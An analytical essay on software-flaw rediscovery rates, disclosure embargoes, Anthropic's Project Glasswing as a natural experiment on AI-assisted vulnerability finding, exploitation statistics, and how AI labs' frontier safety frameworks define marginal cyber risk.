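Duplicates come from people who report flaws, so they measure *d*, the defenders' discovery rate. They are evidence about *a*, the attackers' rate, only under Bachmeyer's assumption that a model which finds a bug for a reporter will also find it for an attacker. That is reasonable if attackers run similar searches, but none of the maintainers described catching an attacker who already had an embargoed flaw.

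Even if some attacker does know the flaw, it doesn't follow that publishing is better. Let *q* be the probability that an attacker already has it. Suppose handling the report in public gets users a fix *s* times as fast, but multiplies the daily harm before the fix by *m*, because everyone can now read about the flaw. If the fix takes W days under embargo and a knowing attacker does harm *h* per day, the expected harm is *qh*W under embargo and *mh*W/*s* in public. Publishing is better only if

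*q* × *s* > *m*.

If an attacker certainly has the flaw, and public work produces a fix three times as fast, publishing helps as long as it less than triples the daily harm. If the probability that an attacker has the flaw, *q*, is one half, publishing helps only if it multiplies the daily harm by less than 1.5. The claim that "others probably know" settles only *q*, and much of the argument on oss-security was about how much publishing speeds up the fix and how much it increases the daily harm.

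Those who want to drop embargoes think *s* is large. Stanley wrote that his projects' private process was overloaded, that accidents were breaking embargoes before fixes were ready, and that public reports would let many more people help. Kelley thought long embargoes were "kind of pointless" given how often well-meaning people had found the same bugs, and resented the effort of coordinating embargoes. Bachmeyer argued that projects should take the faster public route because they can't know who else has used the same tool and kept quiet. Dahlman doubted that the public route would be faster. He thought dropping an embargo interrupts maintainers without getting any extra work done, and that they should save such interruptions for real emergencies.

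The evidence that *m* is large and growing is stronger. Bagnall pointed out that language models make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an attack, so it has become more important for everyone to patch at once. According to *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, Torvalds said that a blog post on the implications of one kernel fix appeared within three hours. Joshua Peisach objected to the kernel's rule on similar grounds, since publishing exposes a little-known bug to a much wider audience. Another participant in the thread said he uses language models to search public bug reports and code reviews for security details. He had reported a flaw to the cloud software project OpenStack, but wouldn't have if he had known that the project would make it public. If many reporters feel the same way, open handling also means that maintainers receive fewer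 reports.

The kernel project keeps the reproducer private to try to reduce *m* without giving up the faster process. Tarreau also leaves unnecessary details out of the notes that accompany his fixes.

In *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (2026), GNOME cut its embargo limit from the traditional 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from August, and called the kernel's immediate disclosure "pretty extreme". GNOME's maintainers usually fix a flaw within one to three weeks or not at all, so most of the 90 days made no difference. Sebastian Pipping, in a message that Coopersmith quotes, hoped other projects would not copy even the 30-day limit, because several reports can arrive at nearly the same time. GNOME's reasoning doesn't depend on rediscovery, and the project thought the shorter limit would probably suit it even without the AI reports.

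Bagnall suspected that the right policy depends on how people install updates. Some of his colleagues seem to spend all their working hours planning OpenStack upgrades, while their own computers update curl automatically. A week's warning is much more useful for the OpenStack upgrades than for the curl updates. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) still recommends coordinated disclosure for everyone.

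Francis Perron of the Linux Foundation wrote that the foundation's planned system would validate and deduplicate findings and prepare a patch before any disclosure. Schaumann (2026), in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, asked whether this conflicted with Perron's promise to involve maintainers early. If the foundation published how many reports it merged and how many days apart they arrived, researchers could calculate a rediscovery rate with a known window and denominator.

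## Project Glasswing: early access to one model as a natural experiment

Duplicate reports can't show what would happen if people lost access to a particular model. Anthropic created a rough test of this in April 2026, when it gave some firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from others. Economists call this a natural experiment because it allows a comparison between the two groups even though nobody designed it as a study. Mosk used it to estimate how access changed the number of flaws that firms disclosed, who found them, and how many of them attackers exploited.

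### Who had the model, and when

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined, and Mosk counts these 13 as the Glasswing firms.

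Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 other, unnamed organisations at launch. On 2 June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Almost any large Western firm could therefore have had the model without Mosk knowing.

Chinese firms could not get early access because Anthropic has, since September 2025, barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from all its models, wherever they operate. Mosk's main comparison group is therefore 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. These firms had their own AI tools, but the UK AI Security Institute found that the leading Chinese models performed about as well on hacking tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier.

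### Comparing two changes

In a simple before-and-after comparison, any growth in disclosures that would have happened without Mythos Preview would look like its effect. Comparing the two groups only after the launch would be no better, because they already differed widely. Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm disclosed 29 flaws a month and the average Chinese firm fewer than one.

Mosk uses difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Suppose a Glasswing firm goes from 20 disclosures a month to 60, while a Chinese firm goes from 10 to 15, a rise of half. If the Glasswing firm's disclosures would also have risen by half without the model, they would have reached 30 a month, so access doubled them.

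He estimates the equation

log(1 + N) = α + δ + β × (Glasswing × Post) + ε,

where N is a firm's disclosures in a month. Each firm has its own α, which absorbs lasting differences such as size, and each month has its own δ, which absorbs anything that affects all firms at once. The term in brackets is one for a Glasswing firm once it has access and zero otherwise, so β measures the extra proportional growth that came with access. The ε is whatever remains unexplained. (Adding 1 to N lets him take the logarithm in months with no disclosures.)

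The method assumes that without Glasswing, the two groups' disclosures would have grown at the same proportional rate. Nobody can check this assumption directly.

### Disclosures more than doubled

Comparing October 2025 to March 2026 with the six months after the launch, Mosk estimates β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is 2.19, disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more per firm and month. The increase was not confined to the flaws that AI finds most easily:

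| Kind of flaw | Increase relative to Chinese firms |
|---|---|
| All | 119% |
| High impact | 151% |
| Exploitable remotely without an account | 111% |
| Memory safety | 90% |
| Flaws that no automatic test can confirm | 105% |
| Present in many released versions | 79% |

"High impact" is a broad category that covers flaws whose potential damage scores above the median. The figure for flaws that no automatic test can confirm is more interesting, because fuzzers tend to miss them.

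The firms don't seem to have been clearing a backlog of old reports. That would have raised the median time between reserving a CVE and publishing it, which instead fell from 75 days to 22.

The 120% increase describes a typical firm, because the logarithm gives equal weight to each firm's proportional growth. Microsoft's monthly disclosures rose from about 100 before the launch to 592 in June to September, and Google's rose from 70 to 671, while the Linux Foundation's and CrowdStrike's barely changed. The simple average per firm rose from 29 to 116. When Mosk uses a method that gives more weight to the firms with the most disclosures, the increase is about 210%.

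### How well the estimate holds up

Mosk repeated the analysis with an imaginary launch in April 2025 and found no effect. Leaving out any one Glasswing firm gives an increase between 100% and 139%. He also checked whether the Chinese government had begun to hold flaws back, which would inflate the estimated increase at the Glasswing firms. Chinese disclosures rose from 157 to 193 a month, and the share that independent bodies published without needing the vendor's cooperation hardly changed. He can't rule out that the authorities withheld flaws that never reached any public database.

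Mosk's estimate changes more when he allows for a separate jump in February. Claude Opus 4.6 became available on 5 February to everyone except Chinese firms, which were barred from all of Anthropic's models. With this change, he gets an increase of 57% from February and a further 63% from access to Mythos Preview. The 57% may include some of Mythos Preview's effect, because it also covers March, when partners already had early access to that model. Still, the effect of Mythos Preview alone could be closer to 60% than to 120%.

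He also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, stopping in May because some of the 26 might have joined in June. This gives an increase of 40%, with a 95% interval from −5% to 107%. The estimate is lower than the one against the Chinese firms, probably partly because it stops earlier. Against the Chinese firms, the increase measured from February was 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second.

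Some of the 26 firms that Mosk counts as having no access also had help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, names one of them, Cloudflare, as a partner. It also reports that Oracle, another of the 26, was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Oracle's disclosures rose from 28 a month to 67 in April and May, and then to 719 in June to September, more than any Glasswing firm's. Oracle's early growth makes the effect of access look smaller, whatever Oracle was using.

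### Flaws outside the public record

Cloudflare's results also show how much these counts can miss. It found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview in about a month, 400 of them of high or critical severity, yet Mosk's data contain no Cloudflare disclosures for April or May. A company can fix bugs in systems it runs itself without publishing a CVE. Similarly, Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that when partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix bugs in their own software without announcing them, the fixes don't appear in Anthropic's public ledger.

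By late May, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month from the 13 firms he studied. The two figures cover different firms and severities, but he concludes that limited capacity to fix flaws may be holding back disclosure. He found no slowdown in how quickly Glasswing firms fixed flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, which tells vendors about flaws that outsiders find. That result covers only flaws that the firms had already fixed and disclosed.

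Outsiders can see more of Anthropic's own search of open-source projects. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, and these may include false positives. Patches exist for 12% of the reported findings but under 2% of all candidates. In June, Schneier (2026) had complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain.

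The ledger also lists duplicates, which might show how often someone else had found the same flaw. It listed two in September and, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), 1,654 by November. That is 4.4% of all candidates, or 23% of the 7,349 findings that Anthropic had made public, if all the duplicates are among them. Neither figure can be treated as a rediscovery rate, because it is unclear whether a "duplicate" matches someone else's report or another of Anthropic's own. The jump in eight weeks also looks more like a change in record-keeping than a change in how often people find the same flaws.

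Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws starting in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). This would give a second finder less time to report a flaw before it becomes public.

### The model or the money

Epoch AI counted CVEs of high or critical severity from 21 notable organisations. The total was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI (2026) later counted about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The highest monthly total before the announcement was about 490. The 21 organisations include Adobe, Intel and others that were not launch partners, so these figures show a general surge rather than the effect of access.

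Epoch AI is unsure how much of the rise came from extra spending. The same uncertainty applies to Mosk's study, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits.

Suppose a firm spends $10,000 a month searching for flaws and finds ten. It then gets a new model, spends $50,000 a month and finds 60. Disclosures have risen sixfold, but if the old model would have found 50 flaws for $50,000, the new model accounts for only ten of the 50 additional flaws. Difference-in-differences can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the spending, because the same firms got the model and the money at the same time. Separating them would require a similar firm that spent $50,000 a month on the old model.

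Other tools arrived in the same months. Google's Big Sleep began searching V8 daily in April, and Microsoft's MDASH and OpenAI's Daybreak followed in May, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June. The 120% estimate includes the effect of anything that helped the Glasswing firms more than the Chinese ones.

Whether this undermines the case for Mythos Preview depends on what "without the model" means. If Anthropic's announcement persuaded firms to search their code, they might never have paid for a search otherwise. Older models could have found the flaws, but these firms might not have used them to look.

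### What happened to outside researchers

If the firms' own AI searches found flaws that outsiders would soon have reported, the outsiders should have had less to report. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who were credited with at least one flaw in 2024 and did not work for a Glasswing firm. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws in that code, relative to a researcher who had not worked on it at all. The first researcher also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other firms outside China, and was just as likely to be active.

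Some AI finds may therefore have replaced human ones, in which case people would have found the flaws anyway, only later. But researchers may also have moved away because they expected less reward for searching code that a strong model was already searching. The flaws they would have found might still be there.

We can roughly estimate how many finds were replaced. Before the launch, the 981 researchers who had done more than half their 2024 work on this code each reported about 0.078 Glasswing flaws a month on average, or 77 together. A 57% fall means 44 fewer a month. Meanwhile, the firms' own teams went from about 4 published finds a month per firm to 32, or roughly 360 more across the 13 firms. If the AI had found all 44 of the missing flaws first, they would make up 12% of that increase.

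That could be too low, because the specialists' reports might have grown without Glasswing. Outside reports to these firms tripled, from 18 to 54 a month per firm. If the specialists' reports would also have tripled, about 130 are missing, equal to 36% of the firms' extra finds. Even then, these specialists would not have reported most of the extra flaws in those months. Other people might have reported them, or the specialists might have found them later.

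The 57% compares specialists with researchers who were newer to this code, so specialists could have fallen behind without reporting fewer flaws than before. The tripling also shows that outside reports as a whole didn't fall. Most of the growth came from people with no credits in 2024, but the number of Glasswing flaws with a finder who had been credited that year also roughly doubled.

The comparison group is also unusual because the regression drops anyone who reported no Glasswing flaws between January 2025 and September 2026, leaving 529 of the 7,237 researchers. So researchers with no earlier record in this code are included only if they later found a flaw in it. Mosk adds that specialists' reports were already declining gradually during 2025, as often happens when a study selects people for an unusually productive year.

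### A smaller share of a larger number

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the flaws in the Glasswing firms' software within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms' share, or about two thirds of its earlier level.

The share can fall even if attacks don't. If attackers exploit the same number of flaws as before while disclosures grow to 2.2 times their earlier level, the share drops to 1.4% / 2.2, or 0.64%. That fall of 0.76 points is most of the effect. The growth in the total number of flaws is probably the better divisor, because the share pools all the firms' flaws. With 3.1 times as many disclosures, the share drops to 0.45%, a fall of 0.95 points, so dilution alone can explain the whole result.

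The Chinese comparison is also weak here because it includes few attacks. In the period Mosk used, attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months of publication, compared with 59 of the Glasswing firms'. Attacks on Chinese products become known late, a median of 175 days after publication.

For this reason he also used the 26 large firms outside China, with data from January 2024 to May 2026. The intervals below follow from his standard errors:

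| Outcome for Glasswing firms | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share exploited within three months (1.9% before) | −1.2 points | −2.2 to −0.2 |
| Share already under attack when published (1.4% before) | −0.9 points | −1.6 to −0.1 |
| Number exploited within three months | −34% | −68% to +38% |
| Number already under attack when published | −29% | −73% to +84% |

Both shares fell significantly, but neither of the corresponding counts did. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

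### Did defenders get there first?

Mosk concludes in his abstract that frontier AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them. This is true in that attackers showed no sign of using the extra flaws. But his analysis does not support the stronger claim that defenders fixed flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used.

The best evidence comes from flaws that were already under attack when the firms published them. Mosk calls these zero-days, a narrower use of the word than elsewhere in this field. If defenders were finding flaws before attackers did, the *number* of zero-days should fall. Their share of published flaws can fall even if the number doesn't, because many zero-days become public only when somebody notices an attack, while a model can find flaws by reading code. Adding thousands of flaws found that way lowers the zero-day share almost automatically.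 Mosk makes this argument himself, calls the lower share "dilution", and says the evidence does not show pre-emption.

So the results fit the dilution reading better, but they don't rule out that access prevented some attacks. The Glasswing firms have only about four such flaws a month, so we would expect about eight in the two months after the launch that this comparison covers. If access had prevented a quarter of them, we would expect six, and chance commonly moves a count of eight by three in either direction. Even if we knew the old rate exactly, we would need about 16 months of data to see a fall of a quarter clearly. Mosk also points out that, before the launch, attackers had already developed most of the exploits they used in these two months.

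The number of attacks that early access should prevent depends on how many hidden flaws the firms' code contained. Over six months, 470 extra disclosures a month come to about 2,800. If attackers pick hidden flaws at random and the code contained 10,000, fixing 2,800 would reduce the four attacks a month to 2.9. If it contained 100,000, the number would fall only to 3.9. Whether flaws are sparse or dense is an old dispute, and six months of attack data can't settle it.

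The number of flaws exploited may also be a poor measure of prevention. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates how likely attackers are to use a published flaw, gave flaws disclosed after the launch about the same scores as earlier ones. The number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Yet the number attackers exploited did not detectably rise, which Mosk thinks is to be expected if attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding flaws. Such attackers would also switch to another flaw when defenders fixed one, so the number exploited would hardly change even if defenders had fixed many flaws that attackers were about to use.

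### Fourteen exploited flaws out of 1,061

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report for the security firm VulnCheck, measured how often attackers had exploited flaws found with AI. He combined his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic with data from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which tracks AI-assisted finds. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%. The rate for all flaws in the first half of 2026 was 1.4%, so he saw no sign that AI-found flaws are more likely to be exploited.

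With 14 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The two percentages also measure different things. The 1.4% is the 495 flaws that joined VulnCheck's list of exploited vulnerabilities in that half-year divided by the roughly 35,000 CVEs published in the same period. Many of the 495 were older flaws. Only about 200 flaws joined the list within 31 days of publication, or about 0.6% of 35,000. So the AI-found flaws may have been exploited more often than other flaws of the same age, though many of the AI-found flaws had been public for longer than 31 days.

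That wouldn't mean that the flaws AI finds are more dangerous. The 14 include flaws in Windows and Linux, and attackers prefer widely used software. In Mosk's data from before the launch, attackers were twice as likely to exploit a flaw in a Glasswing firm's software within two months as one in another firm's, regardless of who had found it. The comparison group also includes any AI-found flaw whose finder didn't mention using AI.

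The figures are also early. The main AI search programmes started only in April and May, as CyberScoop notes, and evidence of exploitation appears a median of 80 days after publication. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and knew of attacks on two of them (0.5%), but many of the 442 had not been public for long.

### What attacks after publication leave out

Suppose an AI system finds 1,000 flaws, their makers publish fixes, and attackers exploit 13 of them afterwards. To judge whether the search made people safer, we would also have to know what attackers would have done if nobody had published those flaws. There are four possibilities for each flaw:

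| | Exploited after publication | Not exploited after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers would have exploited it anyway | Attack happened despite the fix | Attack prevented |
| Attackers would not have exploited it | Publication caused the attack | No effect on attacks |

Exploitation records give the totals for the two columns, 13 and 987, but the benefit of the search depends on how the 987 divide between the two rows. The search prevented a great deal of harm if attackers would otherwise have found and used 200 of the 987 over the next five years, and no harm if they would have used none, but VulnCheck's records would be the same in either case.

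The low exploitation rate does provide evidence about the harm from disclosure, which Rescorla thought was most of the damage from a flaw. If the records are complete, publishing the 1,000 flaws has so far led to attacks on at most 13 that would otherwise have been left alone.

Flaws already under attack when someone publishes them are better evidence of what would have happened without the discovery, because attackers had certainly found them. But this evidence covers only the attacks that somebody noticed. Flaws that attackers were holding in reserve, or would have found a year later, look the same in the records as flaws that no attacker would ever have found.

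## From rediscovery rates to a claim about marginal risk

Nobody can observe what attackers would have found without a given model, but AI companies still have to decide whether and how to release it. They usually discuss the decision in terms of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools. Companies disagree about which existing tools to include in the baseline, and some use more than one baseline in the same document.

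The term "marginal risk" spread in AI policy around 2024, during a dispute over whether companies should let anyone download their models. That year, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that many warnings about downloadable models ignored what people could already do with a web search or older software, and that studies should measure how much harm the models add.

### Which baseline each company names

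OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for hacking ability, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets one:

| Threshold | Criterion | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Today's bottlenecks, with no date given |
| OpenAI, Critical | It can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many important, well-protected systems, with nobody guiding it | Nothing |
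| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | It gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | "a baseline without generative AI" |

(A model can also reach OpenAI's Critical level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.) The Critical threshold depends only on what the model can do, so a model would cross it even if other models could already do the same. OpenAI does use a 2021 baseline at an earlier step, when it decides which kinds of risk to track. A risk must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm at the same scale or cost with tools like those of 2021 and no frontier AI. In May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that this framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

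Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but none for finding software flaws. The threshold for novel biological weapons uses yet another baseline. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of rare experts whom the team would need "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". In October 2024, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company said only that hacking capabilities "require significant investigation".

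The estimate of a new model's marginal risk can change completely with the choice of baseline. Measured against a world without generative AI, it includes the risk from everything earlier models could already do. Using today's public models as the baseline leaves only the risk the new model adds, which shrinks whenever a competitor releases something similar.

Google uses both comparisons. It sets its threshold relative to a world without generative AI, but it also considers other companies' models when deciding whether a release is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". OpenAI allows itself a similar adjustment if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it, and its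 own safeguards must stay stronger than the other developer's.

Those conditions matter because small marginal risks can add up to a large one. Suppose attackers using any one of three similar models would find 60% of a program's flaws, and that the models' finds are independent. The first release takes attackers from nothing to 60%, the second to 84%, and the third to 94%. The third company can truthfully say that its model adds only ten percentage points. If all three models are already public, each company can say this about its own, even though the three together account for the full 94%.

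Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because of a related problem. It used to commit to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. It now argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters, and that if one careful company paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* (2026) that society's response should depend on what Claude Mythos Preview can do, and on the trend, rather than on its lead over other models. He thinks that if OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is just as good, we should worry more, because the capability is spreading faster. That seems right for a government deciding how to prepare, but a company deciding on one release still needs to know how much risk that release would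 add.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Companies announcing a model often compare it with their own previous one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, explains why the company rated its Astra model Critical and reports large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, on 20 recent, serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, Astra produced working attacks far more often than the older model did.

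Carlini and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview once each on about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Opus 4.6 caused 250 to 275 crashes of the two least serious kinds, and Mythos Preview caused 595. They also had both models try to write exploits for Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

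The newer model was a little over twice as good at causing crashes and about 90 times as good at writing exploits. Rediscovery rates concern only finding flaws. Even if other people would have found every flaw a model found, the model could still add a great deal of risk by writing exploits for them.

### A thousand flaws left unfixed for a year

We can at least work out what the available rates imply for the finding half of the problem. Suppose an AI system has found 1,000 serious flaws, and its owner tells nobody for a year. How many of them would outsiders find in that time?

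At RAND's collision rate of 5.7% a year, they would find 57.

For a higher figure, we can use the estimate that maybe a third of Samba's valid security bugs are reported more than once. It came without a time period, so we assume 90 days. If outsiders find a third of the flaws within 90 days, and the discovery rate is constant, the rate is −ln(2/3)/(90/365), or 1.64 a year. At that rate, they find 81% of the flaws within a year (1 − exp(−1.64)), or about 807 flaws.

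Some of these outsiders are attackers, but nobody knows how many. In the competing-rates model from the beginning, the attackers' share of the combined discovery rate is also the share of flaws that they find first:

| Attackers' share of finders | Flaws attackers find first, at 5.7% a year | Flaws attackers find first, at a third in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 40 |
| 10% | 6 | 81 |
| 20% | 11 | 161 |
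| 50% | 29 | 403 |

The answer is between 3 and 403, which differ by a factor of about 140. The difference between the two rates accounts for a factor of 14, and the attackers' share accounts for a factor of ten.

The table assumes that a defender who finds a flaw gets it fixed before any attacker finds it. If the flaws stay open all year no matter who reports them, attackers have longer to search, and the bottom right figure rises from 403 to about 560.

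Changing the assumed 90 days has a large effect as well:

| A third found again within | Rate per year | Found within a year, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 4.9 | 993 |
| 90 days | 1.6 | 807 |
| 180 days | 0.82 | 561 |
| 365 days | 0.41 | 333 |

Even if 90 days is right, 807 is probably too high, because some flaws are much harder to find than others. If outsiders quickly found an easy third of the flaws and then found the rest at only 5.7% a year, they would have found about 370 by the end of the year. Attackers would be the first to find between 19 and 186 of those.

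It also matters who decides that a flaw is serious. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared how Claude and the software's maintainers rated the same flaws in Anthropic's public record. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If that pattern holds, maintainers would consider at most 560 of every 1,000 flaws that Claude considers serious to be serious too.

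The low rate comes from vulnerabilities that a human team kept private before searching with AI became common, and the high rate comes from Samba, a popular project that many people now search with AI. Anthropic's reported findings span 680 projects, many of them presumably less popular than Samba, so their average rediscovery rate could well lie between the two.

These numbers describe the world without the AI system's help, which is what a marginal-risk claim has to subtract. If a defender runs the system and everybody installs the fixes at once, attackers lose the 3 to 403 flaws they would otherwise have found first. If attackers run it, they get all 1,000, which is 597 to 997 more than they would have been first to find. Our ignorance therefore affects the two sides very unequally. The defender's benefit is uncertain by a factor of about 140, but the attackers' gain is uncertain by less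 than a factor of two. (Attackers don't use every flaw they find, so none of these figures is a number of attacks.)

### Why a high rate cuts both ways

Each discovery by the AI system adds less if other people would soon find the same flaw. At the lower rate, outsiders would take an average of 17 years to find each flaw, and at the higher rate about seven months. A developer's claim to have found flaws that nobody else would have found is therefore stronger if the lower rate is correct.

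But a high rate also makes delay more expensive. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, calculated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its 23,019 candidate flaws at its early pace. He expected other researchers using AI to report many of the same flaws in the meantime. If Anthropic reported them at a steady pace over 2.4 years, outsiders would find about 7% before their turn came at the lower rate, and 75% at the higher one. (Many of the candidates may not survive checking, so the real backlog is shorter.)

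Flaws can also stay unpatched after they are reported. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 97. By 2 November, according to Anthropic, it had reported 5,087 and maintainers had patched 629. The number reported but not known to be patched had roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. If all 4,458 are real and still open, outsiders would find about 21 of them in the next 30 days at the lower rate and about 560 at the higher rate.

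Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* advises defenders to assume that bugs in released software "will eventually be found". Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to fix flaws quickly, but should be less impressed when a particular model finds one.

A high rediscovery rate also shortens the delay that a company gains by withholding a model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and restricted access to it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first Critical model, on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that over three days, three leading AI companies either announced models with attack-grade hacking ability or restricted access to them.

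Suppose, for simplicity, that a rival's model exposes all the remaining flaws on the day it comes out, 149 days after the first company decided to withhold its own. The average flaw then stays hidden from outsiders for 147 days at the lower rediscovery rate, instead of the 17 years that rate alone would suggest, and for 109 days at the higher one, instead of seven months. With a rival only five months behind, its release date limits the head start more than the rediscovery rate does.

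This probably understates defenders' head start, because real rivals' models won't expose every flaw at once, especially if they have safeguards. In April 2026, the IAPS policy brief *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* estimated that foreign adversaries could match Mythos Preview by November or sooner. The head start is useful only if defenders fix flaws during it.

### How long an attacker's find stays useful

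An attacker who finds a zero-day and keeps it secret can use it until a defender finds the same flaw and users install a fix. If a fifth of the finders are attackers, defenders find flaws at 80% of the combined rate. A defender would then find the attacker's zero-day after an average of 21 years at the lower rate, or nine months at the higher one.

The difference is greatest for an attacker who keeps a stockpile. Out of 100 zero-days, 91 would still be unknown to defenders after two years at the lower rate, but only seven at the higher rate. To maintain a stockpile of 100, the attacker would need to find about five new ones a year at the lower rate and about 130 at the higher. A human team might struggle to find 130 a year, but an attacker with a capable model and enough computing power might not.

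IAPS suggests that individual zero-days may lose strategic value as more people find the same ones, and that governments with large amounts of computing power could search a target's software when they need a flaw instead of stockpiling flaws in advance. High rediscovery rates would then do more harm to governments that depend on old stockpiles than to those that can search on demand.

The higher rediscovery rate would also do little to stop an attacker who needs a flaw only briefly, because a defender would still have only about a 2.5% chance of finding a given zero-day in any one week. Attackers who expect to lose a flaw within months may also use it sooner and against more targets, because they have less to gain by saving it.

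A flaw can also remain useful to attackers after a defender finds it. IAPS cites a survey of organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% installed patches at least monthly. Some of their systems are so old that the makers no longer provide patches. An attacker could use a flaw against such a target for months or years after it became widely known.

### What a developer would have to publish

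A developer that wants to show what its model adds could replace most of the assumptions above with data:

| Data | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Dates of each find, report and fix | How long other people had to find the flaw |
| Second reports of the same flaws, with dates | How often other people did find it |
| Search budgets, including failed runs | What the same search would cost someone else |
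| Older models' results on the same code and budget | How much the new model adds |
| Fixes, and whether they came before the report | Whether the report led to the repair |

With the first two, anyone could calculate a rediscovery rate the way RAND did. Suppose 1,000 flaws each stay open for 60 days, for a total of 164 years, and outsiders report 100 of them again. The rate is 100/164, or 0.61 a year, with a 95% interval from about 0.50 to 0.74. The two rates used above differ by a factor of 28, so an estimate this precise would be a great improvement. It still wouldn't show how many of the finders were attackers.

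Anthropic publishes the most detailed record of individual flaws among the disclosures discussed here. Its ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November, each with a hash like those in the April announcement. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hashed document includes the project, the code version, the flaw's location, when it was found and how to reproduce it.

Wiblin calls the hashes "preregistered falsifiable claims" and expects Anthropic to lose credibility if it can't back them up. But the hashes provide no evidence about whether anyone else had found the same flaws or soon would have.

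The hashes don't prove the date of discovery either. The ledger gives a "date committed" for each entry, but Anthropic notes that this date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. The gap could be long. The ledger launched in May with 1,611 entries and had not grown by late July, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). To determine whether Anthropic or another finder came first, an outsider would have to rely on the day the hash became public or trust the company's date.

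Anthropic doesn't publish the most useful figure, the total number of flaws it found that outsiders had also found. According to Anthropic, the ledger's "duplicate" label means a repeat of one of the company's own findings, so the 1,654 duplicates in November are Claude's repeat findings and can't serve as a rediscovery rate for outsiders. Anthropic may mark a finding as withdrawn if it matches an already known issue, but it uses the same label for retracted findings and edited entries. Other matches appear only as a verdict on the individual flaw's page.

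The true-positive rate is no help, because it counts a real bug as a success even if someone else had already reported it.

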